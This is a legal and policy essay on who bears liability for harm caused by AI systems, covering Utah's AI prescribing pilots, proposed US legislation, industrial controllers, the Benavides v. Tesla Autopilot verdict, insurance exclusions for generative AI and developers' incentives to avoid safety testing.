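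About three months into the pilot, the state reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents, although outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. Results from the first five months came out in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physicians agreed with those recommendations 91% of the time. The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a physician, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*.

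At those rates, 1,000 requests would produce about 65 renewals that a physician would disagree with. In the second phase, all 65 would reach a pharmacy before a physician saw them. These disagreements are not necessarily errors, since reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, according to slides from the State of Utah. But the sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic. The American College of Physicians also objected that agreement rates alone cannot show that the system is safe when no physician reviews renewals first.

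The state has tightened some terms. Each group of drugs now requires its own 250 supervised prescriptions, and Doctronic can no longer renew flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, or butalbital, a headache drug. The office also proposed that the system ask about signs of bleeding before renewing a blood thinner, and that patients see a physician after about 90 days. A patient could cite those proposals in court as evidence of what reasonable care required.

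Officials chose not to require access to the patient's full medical record, though they acknowledged that such records matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic mainly treats. They also noted that covering doctors often approve refills with limited individual review, and that pharmacists can issue emergency refills from dispensing records. Comparing the AI with these practices may be fair when deciding whether to allow a trial. The comparison is less appealing as a legal standard, because malpractice law defers to customary practice, and the AI could be held only to the standard of hurried doctors when it could easily do better.

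The trial's first 12 months ended in October 2026, and continuing it required a new decision by the state. Utah has meanwhile gone further with another company, Nolla Health, whose AI can issue a first prescription for mild or moderate acne. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reported that physicians would approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and review those for about 500 more afterwards. Acne creams are a sensible place to start because mistakes with them seldom do lasting harm.

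Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke asked in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) whether Nolla's system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA review before the trial. Software that deals directly with patients and sends prescriptions to pharmacies does not fit the exclusion well, because it does not make recommendations to a professional. Doctronic regards its AI as practising medicine, which states regulate. Its executives would not tell Perrone whether they had sought the FDA's permission, and the FDA said it had not authorised any AI chatbots. Without FDA approval, neither company could use *Riegel* to defeat an injured patient's claim.

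### The RISE Act

U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act (*S. 2081*, 2025) would protect developers much more broadly. It would make a developer immune from civil liability for its product's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor, uses the product to serve a client. The bill was due to take effect in December 2025 but has not become law.

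To qualify for immunity, the developer would have to publish a model specification and a model card, which describes the system's training data, performance and limits. It could redact trade secrets from the specification only if they were unrelated to safety. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of known failures and suitable uses. Immunity would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

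The best argument for the bill is that doctors need this information and often lack it. A physician who knows that a model is unreliable for children can avoid using it on them. According to the bill's findings, unclear liability also slows the adoption of useful AI. Each doctor can examine the patient, but a developer whose model advises thousands of doctors cannot. Patients could still sue the doctor for malpractice. The Bernstein study adds some support, since published error rates could help a jury judge a doctor fairly.

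But the RISE Act goes well beyond the learned intermediary doctrine, which covers only warnings. It would also block claims over careless testing and defective design. A developer that documented that its model tended to confuse two drug concentrations could leave the fault unfixed and remain immune, unless a court considered that reckless. If a doctor reasonably relied on the model, the patient could then recover damages from neither the doctor nor the developer.

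The rule on updates has a similar weakness. A developer would have 30 days after discovering a serious new failure to update its documents, and it would still be immune if the model injured a patient on day 20. It would lose immunity only if its failure to update in time caused a later injury. A developer would also have less to disclose if it avoided looking for failures.

The immunity clause also does not distinguish advice from action. If a physician switches on an autonomous pump, the developer could argue that a professional was using it, even though nobody checked the dose. Accepting this argument would extend immunity to cases without its main justification, the doctor's judgment. Doctronic would have a weaker argument in its later phases, because the patient uses the system and the named physician may never see the request.

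The AI LEAD Act takes the opposite approach. Its product liability rules would extend to AI in health care (Hooper Lundy, *Durbin, Hawley Join to Introduce Products Liability Cause of Action Bill*, 2025), so doctors would share the risk with developers.

### How each rule would affect the pump

In the earlier pump example, thorough care cost $500,000 and cut expected harm from $1 million to $50,000, while basic care cost $200,000 and cut it to $400,000.

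With RISE Act immunity, neither level of care would help the developer in court, but its customers might still pay for safety. A hospital that had to compensate every injured patient would save $950,000 by insisting on thorough care from the developer, well above the extra $500,000 it would cost. But under malpractice law, the hospital pays only when it or its staff were careless. If that carelessness accounted for half of the harm, thorough care would save the hospital $475,000, less than it cost. The hospital would choose basic care instead, which would save it $300,000 and cost $200,000.

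Under premarket approval, the FDA's requirements would determine how much care the developer must take. If the agency required thorough care, the developer would have to provide it to sell the pump, which could work better than waiting for lawsuits. If the agency could verify only basic care, the developer would have no legal reason to spend the other $300,000. 510(k) clearance leaves more of the pressure from tort law in place, although the FDA examines the pump less closely.

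Malpractice law would mainly affect hospitals. Once the model acts alone, a hospital can reduce its liability by choosing patients carefully, setting narrow limits and ensuring that someone answers the alarms. These precautions are useful but cannot fix a model that confuses drug concentrations. Increasing nurses' liability would achieve even less, and might lead hospitals to have them sign for doses they have no time to check.

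Strict liability for the additional injuries caused by the machine's actions would lead the developer to take thorough care, provided it could pay damages and patients brought claims. If the FDA had approved the device, however, *Riegel* would probably bar these claims too, because they would arise under state law. Unless Congress created an exception or a federal right to compensation, strict liability would apply to pumps that the FDA had only cleared, while developers of new high-risk controllers would remain largely immune.

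## Agents in plants, warehouses and vehicles

Plants install most industrial control software without prior approval from any US agency, so the developer of a valve controller has no equivalent of the FDA approval that can protect a medical pump's developer from liability. The claims an injured person can bring depend largely on whether they work at the plant.

### The injured worker

Suppose the model opens the drain on the pressurised tank and injures a maintenance technician standing beside it. Workers' compensation, an insurance scheme that employers pay for, covers his medical treatment and part of his lost wages, whoever was at fault. In exchange, in nearly every US state, he gives up tort claims against his employer, including negligence, and gets nothing for pain and suffering.

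He can still sue other companies, so his lawyer will look for whoever made the valve, the controller or the model. If he wins, the plant's insurer can usually recover the benefits it paid him from his award.

This arrangement can shift most of the cost to the developer even when the plant is more to blame. Suppose the injury costs the technician $2 million, workers' compensation pays $500,000 of that, and a jury puts 60% of the fault on the plant for letting people near the drain while the model was running. The table compares the technician with a neighbour who suffers the same injury, on the assumption that the insurer recovers its full $500,000.

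| Injured person and rule | Developer pays | Plant and its insurer pay |
|---|---|---|
| Worker, developer owes the full award | $2m | $0 |
| Worker, employer contributes up to the value of its benefits | $1.5m | $0.5m |
| Worker, developer owes only its own share | $0.8m | $0 |
| Neighbour, each owes its own share | $0.8m | $1.2m |

The second rule comes from *Lambertson v. Cincinnati Corp.* (1977), in which a machine crushed a worker's arm. The jury blamed his employer for 60% of the accident and the machine's maker for 25%. Minnesota's highest court made the employer contribute, but no more than it owed in workers' compensation. Many states require no contribution. Under the third rule, the technician recovers $800,000 of his $2 million loss.

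Now suppose a $100,000 gas detector would lower the chance of such an injury by 10 percentage points, preventing $200,000 of expected harm. If a neighbour is at risk, the detector saves the plant $120,000 in expected damages, so buying it makes sense. If only workers are at risk, it saves the plant $50,000 under the Minnesota rule and nothing under the other two.

The developer has a better incentive when it owes the full award, but it can't control who walks past the tank. It may then raise its price or ask the plant to reimburse it.

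The plant has more to lose than the table shows. If the technician cannot prove a defect, nobody repays the insurer, and larger employers' premiums rise with their claims. Safety inspectors can also fine the plant. In some states, a worker can sue an employer that knew an injury was virtually certain. In New Jersey, *Laidlow v. Hariton Machinery* (2002) allowed such a claim to proceed against a company that kept the guard on a rolling mill disabled except when inspectors came. A plant that switched off the model's limits to raise output might face a similar claim.

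The gap is larger when employers build their own machines. Amazon, for example, develops many of the robots in its warehouses. Most states do not let workers sue their employer as the manufacturer, so a worker hurt by an in-house robot may have only workers' compensation, unless another company supplied a faulty part.

### Parts, integrators and expert buyers

Industrial robots already raise the question of which maker to sue. In 2015 Wanda Holbrook, a technician at a car-parts plant in Michigan, died when a robot crushed her head. According to her husband's lawsuit, the robot had crossed into a section of the line where it should not have been. He sued five companies, including the robot maker FANUC and the integrator Prodomax (an integrator combines machines from several suppliers into a working line).

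Courts generally treat a company that assembles and sells a finished system as its manufacturer. Under the Restatement's 1998 volume on product liability, a component supplier is liable only if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier played a substantial part in integrating the component into the system and the integration made the system defective.

In *Zaza v. Marquess & Nell* (1996), scalding water overflowed from a tank at a Maxwell House coffee plant and burned a worker. The company that fabricated the tank had followed the buyer's specifications, which left the safety devices for others to install. New Jersey's highest court held that the fabricator was not liable.

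A supplier can also leave it to a knowledgeable buyer to warn the people who will use a material. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), California's highest court said this is allowed only if the supplier actually and reasonably relies on the buyer to give the warning. The developer of an AI valve controller could reasonably expect a large chemical company to know the dangers of a toxic release, but not to know how the model behaves when a sensor fails.

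New York has a related rule for optional safety equipment. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), a reversing school bus hit a driver whose employer had declined to buy a back-up alarm. The state's highest court rejected her design claim against the manufacturer because the employer knew about the alarm and was better placed to judge whether its yard needed one.

If a plant similarly declined a monitor for its valve model, the technician might lose his design claim against the developer and still be unable to sue the plant. A neighbour could at least sue the plant for declining the monitor.

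### Whether a general-purpose model is a component

Suppose the controller company sends sensor readings over the internet to another company's general-purpose model and turns the replies into valve commands. The model's supplier would argue that, like a steelmaker, it cannot foresee every use of its product. The suppliers of Teflon for jaw implants won nearly all their cases on similar grounds.

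The comparison is fair if the controller company connected a chatbot to a pressurised tank without a fixed limit, because the mistake was then in the integration. But a steelmaker can't alter a beam after a builder has installed it, whereas the model's supplier computes every reply and can replace the model overnight. If an update made the model confuse two units of pressure, the component itself would be defective. If the supplier's engineers had also helped adapt the model to valves, the supplier might have participated enough to share liability for the whole system.

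A rare bad command that nobody can trace to a particular fault is harder to classify. A court could call it a defect in the model or a known weakness of all such models, which the integrator should have guarded against. The second view seems better when the supplier has disclosed the weakness, because the controller company can add the $70,000 limit and the supplier cannot. It is less convincing if the supplier advertised its model as ready to run plants. No US court appears to have settled the question, and *Garcia* ended before the component claim against Google reached trial.

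### When the machine damages only the plant

If a bad command wrecks the distillation tower but injures nobody, the plant may have no tort claim. The main authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval Inc.* (1986), which concerned four oil supertankers. Design defects damaged the turbines on three of them, and steam damaged a turbine on the fourth because a valve was installed backwards. The companies that had chartered the ships sued the turbines' maker for more than $8 million in repairs and lost income.

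The justices unanimously held that a manufacturer in a commercial relationship has no tort duty to stop its product from damaging itself. An injury can overwhelm a person, but a business can insure its equipment, negotiate a warranty, or accept a weaker warranty for a lower price. As in other economic loss cases, the justices also feared a chain of further claims, here from companies that had hired ships from the charterers. The decision applies maritime law, but most states follow a similar rule on land.

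Much then depends on what counts as "the product". *Saratoga Fishing Co. v. J. M. Martinac & Co* (1997) treated equipment added by a ship's first user as other property, separate from the ship as first built and outfitted. By analogy, a tower that a contractor delivered together with its AI controller would be part of the product. A tower that had stood for 20 years before the plant bought the controller would be other property, so the plant might have a tort claim. Some states would still limit the plant to contract claims. In *Neibarger v. Universal Cooperatives* (1992), Michigan's highest court applied that limit to dairy farmers who said that faulty milking systems had harmed their cows.

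In *East River*, the U.S. Supreme Court also rejected an exception for near misses. One tanker, the *Stuyvesant*, had lost much of its power during a severe storm in the Gulf of Alaska, and a lower-court judge would have allowed a tort claim because the defect had put the ship in danger. The Court found tests based on the degree of danger too uncertain for manufacturers to plan around.

That reasoning suits turbines better than AI controllers. If the model opens the wrong valve and an automatic shut-off prevents a toxic release, the developer may owe the plant only what the contract provides. The near miss costs the developer very little, even though it may be the clearest warning that the model will eventually hurt someone.

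The girl next door has none of the protections that justify these rules. She has no warranty or workers' compensation, and she did not accept more risk for a lower price. Her tort claim therefore matters more to her than the technician's does to him, and it puts pressure on both the developer and the plant.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU also regulates machines before they injure anyone. Its Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It singles out systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function, such as stopping a warehouse robot when a person steps in front of it. An independent body must assess these systems before they go on sale, but manufacturers can assess many other machines themselves.

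The manufacturer must set limits that the system cannot exceed, even as it learns. The machine must record data about its safety decisions and keep the data for a year. It must also be possible to correct the machine at any time. Under the EU's product liability directive, breaking one of these rules could lead a court to presume that the machine is defective.

These special requirements would probably not apply to the model at Yokkaichi if a company installed it in Europe, because the tower relies on conventional shut-offs for safety rather than on the model. The regulation therefore gives developers a reason to leave safety functions to simpler technology. That is sensible when a simple limit works, but it could discourage them from using a learning system that detects people better than an ordinary sensor. It is also debatable whether "self-evolving" covers a model that stopped learning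 before its manufacturer sold it.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Court cases about vehicles are the fullest record of how courts treat a machine that acts while a person is supposed to be watching it. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

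The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes the pretrial evidence. Autopilot had limited the car to 45 mph, but McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator. The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the SUV, but it did not brake or sound an alert about them. McGee told the police that he hadn't been looking, and accepted that driving safely was his job. He also testified that he had expected the car to avoid a crash.

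Tesla had evidence that the driver was not paying attention. In the three months he had owned the car, it had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. He had learned to pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and switch the system on again. According to the owner's manual, the steering feature was only for highways and similar roads, but the car let him use it on a two-lane county road.

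Judge Beth Bloom let the jury consider whether the design was defective because it allowed Autopilot on unsuitable roads and monitored drivers poorly. She also allowed a claim over inadequate warnings but dismissed one for negligent misrepresentation. The defence law firm WSHB explains that the dismissed claim depended on reliance on Tesla's statements, and Tesla owed the victims no duty that could support such a claim.

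In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee, who had already settled, and 33% to Tesla. Tesla owes $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages (Insurance Journal, 2026). Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share of the loss, so the $42.6 million in compensation is 33% of a total of about $129 million.

It mattered in the Tesla case that the victims were bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would have recovered nothing.

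Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It warns that companies will leave out safety features if adding one exposes them to liability for not adding more. Braking for hazards outside the car's lane, for instance, could also make cars stop for things that aren't there and cause rear-end collisions.

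The argument is convincing about braking but weaker about restricting where Autopilot works. The plaintiffs had evidence that General Motors already did this, and Tesla's manual told drivers not to use the feature on such roads. Tesla's best point may be causation, because one of the plaintiffs' experts conceded that it would be speculation to say McGee would have left his phone alone without Autopilot.

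The punitive award looks more vulnerable. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to a Chinese-language report, 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). That limit would be about $128 million if based only on Tesla's share of the compensation. If the judges based it on the victims' whole loss, the award would already be below the limit.

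If the verdict is upheld, it will be a useful precedent for cases involving plants. A developer whose software records an operator approving valve changes without reading them would have trouble arguing that the operator's carelessness was unforeseeable. The 23 lockouts also show that collecting such evidence does not make anyone safer unless the developer acts on it.

### Cars without a driver

In *Benavides*, the driver bore two-thirds of the fault, but a driverless car has no driver to share it. If a driverless taxi caused the same crash and its operator were found solely responsible, the operator would owe all $129 million in compensation. Carscoops reports that Tesla's driverless cars already run on public roads in Austin, Texas, so Tesla now faces this risk itself.

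A company that builds and runs its own self-driving taxis is both developer and deployer. Texas treats the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law, though that does not settle who pays damages. Product liability may fit badly because the company sells rides, not cars. Negligence fits better than it does in most AI cases because traffic law already defines careful driving. A court can establish that a taxi ran a red light without examining how its model works. No similar public code covers the operation of valves in a plant, but the plant's permits and written operating limits could provide a standard of care.

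As with approval buttons, companies have a reason to keep a person nominally in charge. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking away from the road. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The case was criminal and did not address Uber's civil liability, but it shows how easily blame can fall on the person who was supposed to be watching.

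*Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (Marchant and Bazzi, 2020) concluded that manufacturers were right to worry about how juries would treat them. Other scholars would replace much of this litigation. Public Citizen's abstract, *Manufacturers' liability for crashes in automated vehicles*, outlines Abraham and Rabin's plan to make manufacturers strictly responsible for crashes once automated cars dominate the roads. Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* compares such a change to the introduction of workers' compensation. Shavell, however, argues that the usual form of strict liability would do little to prevent collisions.

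### Shavell's proposal to pay the state

Shavell (2020), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, considers two driverless cars that collide, each causing $25,000 of harm to the other's owner, for a total cost to society of $50,000. Without liability, each owner bears $25,000. If each is strictly liable to the other, each is compensated for their own $25,000 loss but pays $25,000 for the other's, so each still bears $25,000. If p(x) is the probability of a crash when an owner spends x on safety, and h is the harm to each owner, the owner minimises x + p(x)h, while the cost to society is x + 2p(x)h.

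Suppose a $700 sensor lowers the chance of a crash between two cars by two percentage points, which prevents $1,000 of expected harm. Half of that harm would fall on the other car, so the sensor saves its owner only $500, and the owner doesn't buy it. Owners also travel too much, because they don't bear the risk that each extra mile poses to others. Shavell shows that making manufacturers strictly liable for harm to the other car gives the same result. Manufacturers would pass the cost of that liability on to their customers, but customers would no longer bear their own losses, so the sensor would still save them only $500.

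Under the proposed solution, each owner or manufacturer would pay the state for the harm to the other side. An owner would then bear their own $25,000 loss and pay another $25,000 for the other car, either directly or through the manufacturer's charges, so the sensor would be worth buying. Victims would rely on their own insurance to compensate them. The two sides could save $50,000 between them by hiding the crash, but the cars' electronic records would make that difficult.

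The claim that strict liability makes no difference depends on buyers being able to judge how safe a car is. In the model, they choose a level of safety and pay for it. Real buyers cannot inspect driving software, so without liability a manufacturer could sell them a car that is less safe than they believed. Making manufacturers pay for crashes would then improve safety, though perhaps not enough.

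The proposal could also suit a warehouse yard where two companies' driverless trucks damage each other and both keep logs. It suits the chemical plant much less well, because nearly all the harm from the gas released by the drain valve falls on the neighbours, and a developer that compensates them in full already faces the whole cost. Shavell doubts that paying the state would add much in such cases. Under the proposal, the girl next door would also have to rely on whatever insurance her family had.

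## What liability needs around it

The company that a court holds liable for an AI accident may not end up paying for it. Its contracts can pass the cost to a customer, and an insurer may cover the rest. Many cases never reach a finding of liability because the injured person cannot obtain the evidence.

### Contracts that move the loss

Developers use contract clauses to limit their losses. A disclaimer rules out promises that the law would otherwise read into a sale. A cap limits the damages a customer can recover, and an indemnity makes the customer reimburse the developer if someone else sues the developer. Doctronic's terms for its prescription service combined a disclaimer with a cap. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 capped damages at $100 or the previous year's fees, whichever was greater.

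Such terms do not bind the patient on the infusion pump or the girl beside the chemical plant, who never agreed to them. A developer can still limit its losses from their claims with an indemnity. Suppose an accident costs $10 million and the contract makes the hospital reimburse the pump's developer for everything above $1 million. A developer that takes no care then expects to pay $100,000. Basic care would raise its expected total cost to $240,000 and thorough care to $505,000, so even a developer with billions would take none, as would one with only $1 million.

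The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) says that developers routinely shift responsibility onto smaller companies that have little ability to test or fix a model. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* asks whether small businesses should bear losses they could not have foreseen, such as those from a prompt injection attack, in which an outsider slips instructions to an AI system.

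These clauses do less damage when the customer can judge what it is buying. A hospital that must pay for all the harm has good reason to insist that the seller take basic care. The hospital would also benefit from thorough care, but it cannot verify the extra work any better than a court can, so the contract secures only basic care. Patients have no say in the contract. LawAI notes that users can take their business elsewhere after an AI system harms them, which gives them leverage that third parties lack.

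The institute's bill would void terms that shift a frontier developer's liability onto other businesses. The AI LEAD Act would also make some contract clauses unenforceable, including clauses in user terms, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Federal and state attorneys general could sue for civil penalties.

A rule voiding every indemnity seems too broad, because the hospital sometimes causes the accident. Anat Lior told Axios that frontier labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies hosting or deploying a model may deserve a share. Many US states have a narrower rule for building work, under which a contractor cannot make a subcontractor pay for the contractor's own negligence. A similar rule for AI would let the hospital agree to pay for errors in its drug database but not for faults in the model.

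### How insurance can reward care

Insurance can weaken deterrence because the insurer pays for accidents, but it can also restore deterrence by encouraging safety. Weil and colleagues point out that car insurers already advise drivers and offer discounts for safe driving, and suggest that AI insurers could similarly tie premiums to safety standards and certification.

In the pump example, an insurer that set its premium equal to the expected harm would charge $400,000 to a developer that took basic care and $50,000 to one that took thorough care. The $350,000 discount is more than the $300,000 cost of the extra precautions, so a developer would take them. If the insurer charged both developers the same, neither would have a financial reason to take thorough care.

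The insurer therefore has to audit. Thorough care leaves society only $50,000 better off than basic care, so auditing each hospital's system separately would not be worthwhile if each audit cost more than that. But if 1,000 hospitals use the same model, the insurer can examine the model once and spread the cost. It can also demand test results that a hospital would never see.

### Why insurers are excluding AI

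At first, insurers covered many AI losses by default because their policies did not mention AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard US policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three of them.

| Form | What it excludes when generative AI is involved | A claim it might exclude |
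|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | A toxic release or a defamatory answer |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | A defamatory answer |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work | An overdose from a pump the company sold |

An insurer can therefore stop covering harm from a model's words while still covering physical injuries, or do the reverse for products. Purely financial losses usually fall under other policies, such as errors and omissions cover for bad professional work. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for that market that extends to a policyholder's failure to spot AI content from a third party.

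The ISO forms will probably cause disputes over what counts as generative AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, reports that the definition in CG 40 47 covers trained models that can "create content or responses", including text and code. An agent built on a language model clearly fits. The controller at Yokkaichi is harder to classify because it outputs valve settings. An insurer could argue that these are responses, and the policyholder could argue that they are neither content nor responses. The exclusion also applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI, so an insurer might invoke it when a nurse misreads an AI-drafted order. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

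Insurers worry most that one error can repeat everywhere. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI camera on a production line, which could pass thousands of identical defective units before anyone noticed. Insurers also have little loss history for setting prices.

The pump example shows why repetition matters. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 0.5% chance per year of a $10 million accident. If the accidents are independent, the insurer expects five a year, costing $50 million, and in about 99.8% of years it will pay for no more than 12, or $120 million. If instead there is a 0.5% chance each year that a single flaw causes the accident at every hospital at once, the average yearly loss is still $50 million, but the insurer needs $10 billion available for the one bad year in 200.

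Nobody yet knows how widely insurers will use the exclusions. AIG, Berkley and Great American have asked regulators to let them limit AI claims, according to S&P Global. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported that 2,369 generative-AI exclusion records were in force by August and that no state-licensed insurer offered a product to replace the lost cover. Joe Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, told Insurance Journal that without exclusions some insurers might refuse to cover a business at all. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, expects other insurers to charge extra for AI risks instead.

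A few insurers sell AI cover. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI tool performs worse than the insurer initially expected. A mistake alone does not trigger payment. The policy suits a model whose accuracy declines, but it might not pay for a tenfold overdose if the model's error rate had not risen. Another start-up, Testudo, plans to insure AI risks.

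Insurance exclusions affect large and small developers differently. A large developer that loses its cover has more of its own money at stake, so it has more reason to be careful. A small one may be unable to pay for the harm it causes, which gives it less reason to be careful and leaves its victims without compensation.

### Compulsory cover and a public backstop

Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy for judgment-proof companies. The start-up with $2 million took no care under strict liability because most of the $10 million loss would fall on others. If the law required it to buy full cover and the insurer could check its precautions, its premium would reflect the whole loss, and thorough care would become its cheapest option.

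A duty to insure works only if insurers are willing to sell the cover. If they are not, the duty amounts to a ban on release. A ban might be reasonable for a model that could cause a catastrophe, but it would also keep a useful pump controller off the market only because it was new and insurers could not yet price its risk.

Some losses may be too large for any insurer. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes a report, co-written by Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, that compares AI with terrorism. After the September 11 attacks caused more than $40 billion in insured losses, insurers restricted terrorism cover until the government agreed to share the largest losses. The report acknowledged critics' point that AIUC, a company connected with it, would profit from a market for specialist AI cover. AIUC may well exaggerate the problem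 of correlated losses for that reason, but the problem does not depend on its motives.

Nuclear power offers a more developed precedent. Under the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large US nuclear plant must carry private insurance, currently $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the large reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The Act caps liability at that total, and Congress must decide how to deal with any remaining loss.

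A shared pool gives each company a reason to care about the others' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US reactor owners set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. AI developers that had to pay for a rival's disaster might want similar inspections. But there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors, so each would have to contribute much more, and a disaster that bankrupted one might leave several others short of money. Close cooperation between competitors could also raise antitrust problems. *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a post by Senator Josh Hawley objecting to an antitrust exemption for AI companies.

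Copying the nuclear rules exactly would also put the burden on the wrong company. They concentrate liability on the plant operator, whose counterpart in AI is the deployer, and largely protect the reactor's supplier. An AI developer knows more about its model than a hospital or chemical plant does and can fix it everywhere at once, so the developer should insure and contribute. The liability cap is another weakness, because a company has no financial reason to reduce losses above it. A government could charge developers for this protection, but it would have to estimate the probability of a disaster, which is also what made punitive damages so hard to set.

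### The incentive not to look for dangers

Ramakrishnan argues that fear of lawsuits can discourage a developer from testing its model, since the results may help plaintiffs prove causation and win punitive damages. In other dangerous industries, regulators often require companies to test their products anyway. Ramakrishnan finds the lack of such requirements for AI especially worrying because most of the expertise is inside the companies that would have to disclose the danger.

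Suppose there is a 20% chance that a pump model has a hidden fault, which would cost the developer $3 million in expected damages. A $200,000 test would find the fault, and a $500,000 repair would reduce those damages to $1 million. The developer expects to pay $600,000 without the test and $500,000 with it, so testing is worthwhile. Now suppose juries double the damages when they see that the developer knew about the fault. The table shows how different legal rules would change the decision.

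| Rule | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the test and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation only | $600,000 | $500,000 |
| Damages double if the developer knew | $600,000 | $700,000 |
| Damages double if the developer knew or failed to test | $1.2m | $700,000 |
| Juries never see the test results | $600,000 | $500,000 |

In the second case the developer is better off not knowing. Strict liability does not remove this problem, and Ramakrishnan shows how it can encourage a riskier kind of release. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can log who uses it and how, while one that publishes the model's weights cannot. Victims of a cyberattack may then be unable to prove which model the attacker used, which helps the developer avoid liability. Under negligence, the developer has to weigh that advantage against the risk that a jury will find publication careless,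 a risk it does not face under strict liability.

**Penalties for not looking.** The third rule in the table resembles a suggestion by Ramakrishnan to charge a developer extra if it failed to discover and disclose a harmful incident, or did not take reasonable steps to do so. Legislatures could also penalise developers that hire no independent evaluators or, after a catastrophe, make their directors personally liable. Another of these proposals would penalise a company after certain catastrophes for omitting a precaution that a comparable developer used. That would help courts judge whether a company took enough care while industry customs are still forming, but might discourage developers from sharing new precautions with competitors.

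**Logging and incident reports.** Mandatory logs help patients prove causation, and mandatory incident reports help people who have not yet been hurt. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. On 9 October the Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force went further, telling companies to immediately disclose incidents involving their models and, Eastland reports, threatening unspecified consequences. A clear duty would be more useful, particularly for near misses, which seldom lead to lawsuits but which every other plant using the model needs to know about.

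**Protecting test results.** US law already shields some safety information from civil suits. Courts generally cannot admit the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in damages cases, and a 2005 federal statute protects information that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations. Another rule stops plaintiffs from using a repair made after an accident to prove negligence or a defect, but it does not protect tests that a company ran before the accident, which a pump developer may be afraid to run.

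Lawmakers could extend protection to results that a developer promptly gives to a regulator and acts on. They would have to let plaintiffs obtain the underlying facts, as the hospital statute does with patients' original medical records. Otherwise a developer could hide its most damaging documents by putting them in a protected report. The protection also should not cover a developer that finds a dangerous fault and sells the pump unchanged.

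### Safe harbours and weak standards

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets set conditions. Haykel calls this the "carrot", in contrast to the "stick" of tort liability, and describes giving companies immunity in exchange for third-party audits and disclosure. In principle, companies that no longer fear lawsuits will be more open about what they do, and auditors can find problems before anyone is hurt.

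The main objection to a safe harbour is that it fixes the standard of care at whatever auditors can check now. If basic care earns the pump's developer full immunity, the developer has no legal reason to do more, even if a new test later makes thorough care much cheaper. If developers also choose and pay their auditors, the auditors have a reason to be lenient.

Lawmakers can reduce this problem by updating the standard. Ohio gives companies a defence to some lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme follows a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. When that framework changes, companies have a year to meet the new version. But an up-to-date standard still omits precautions that auditors cannot verify.

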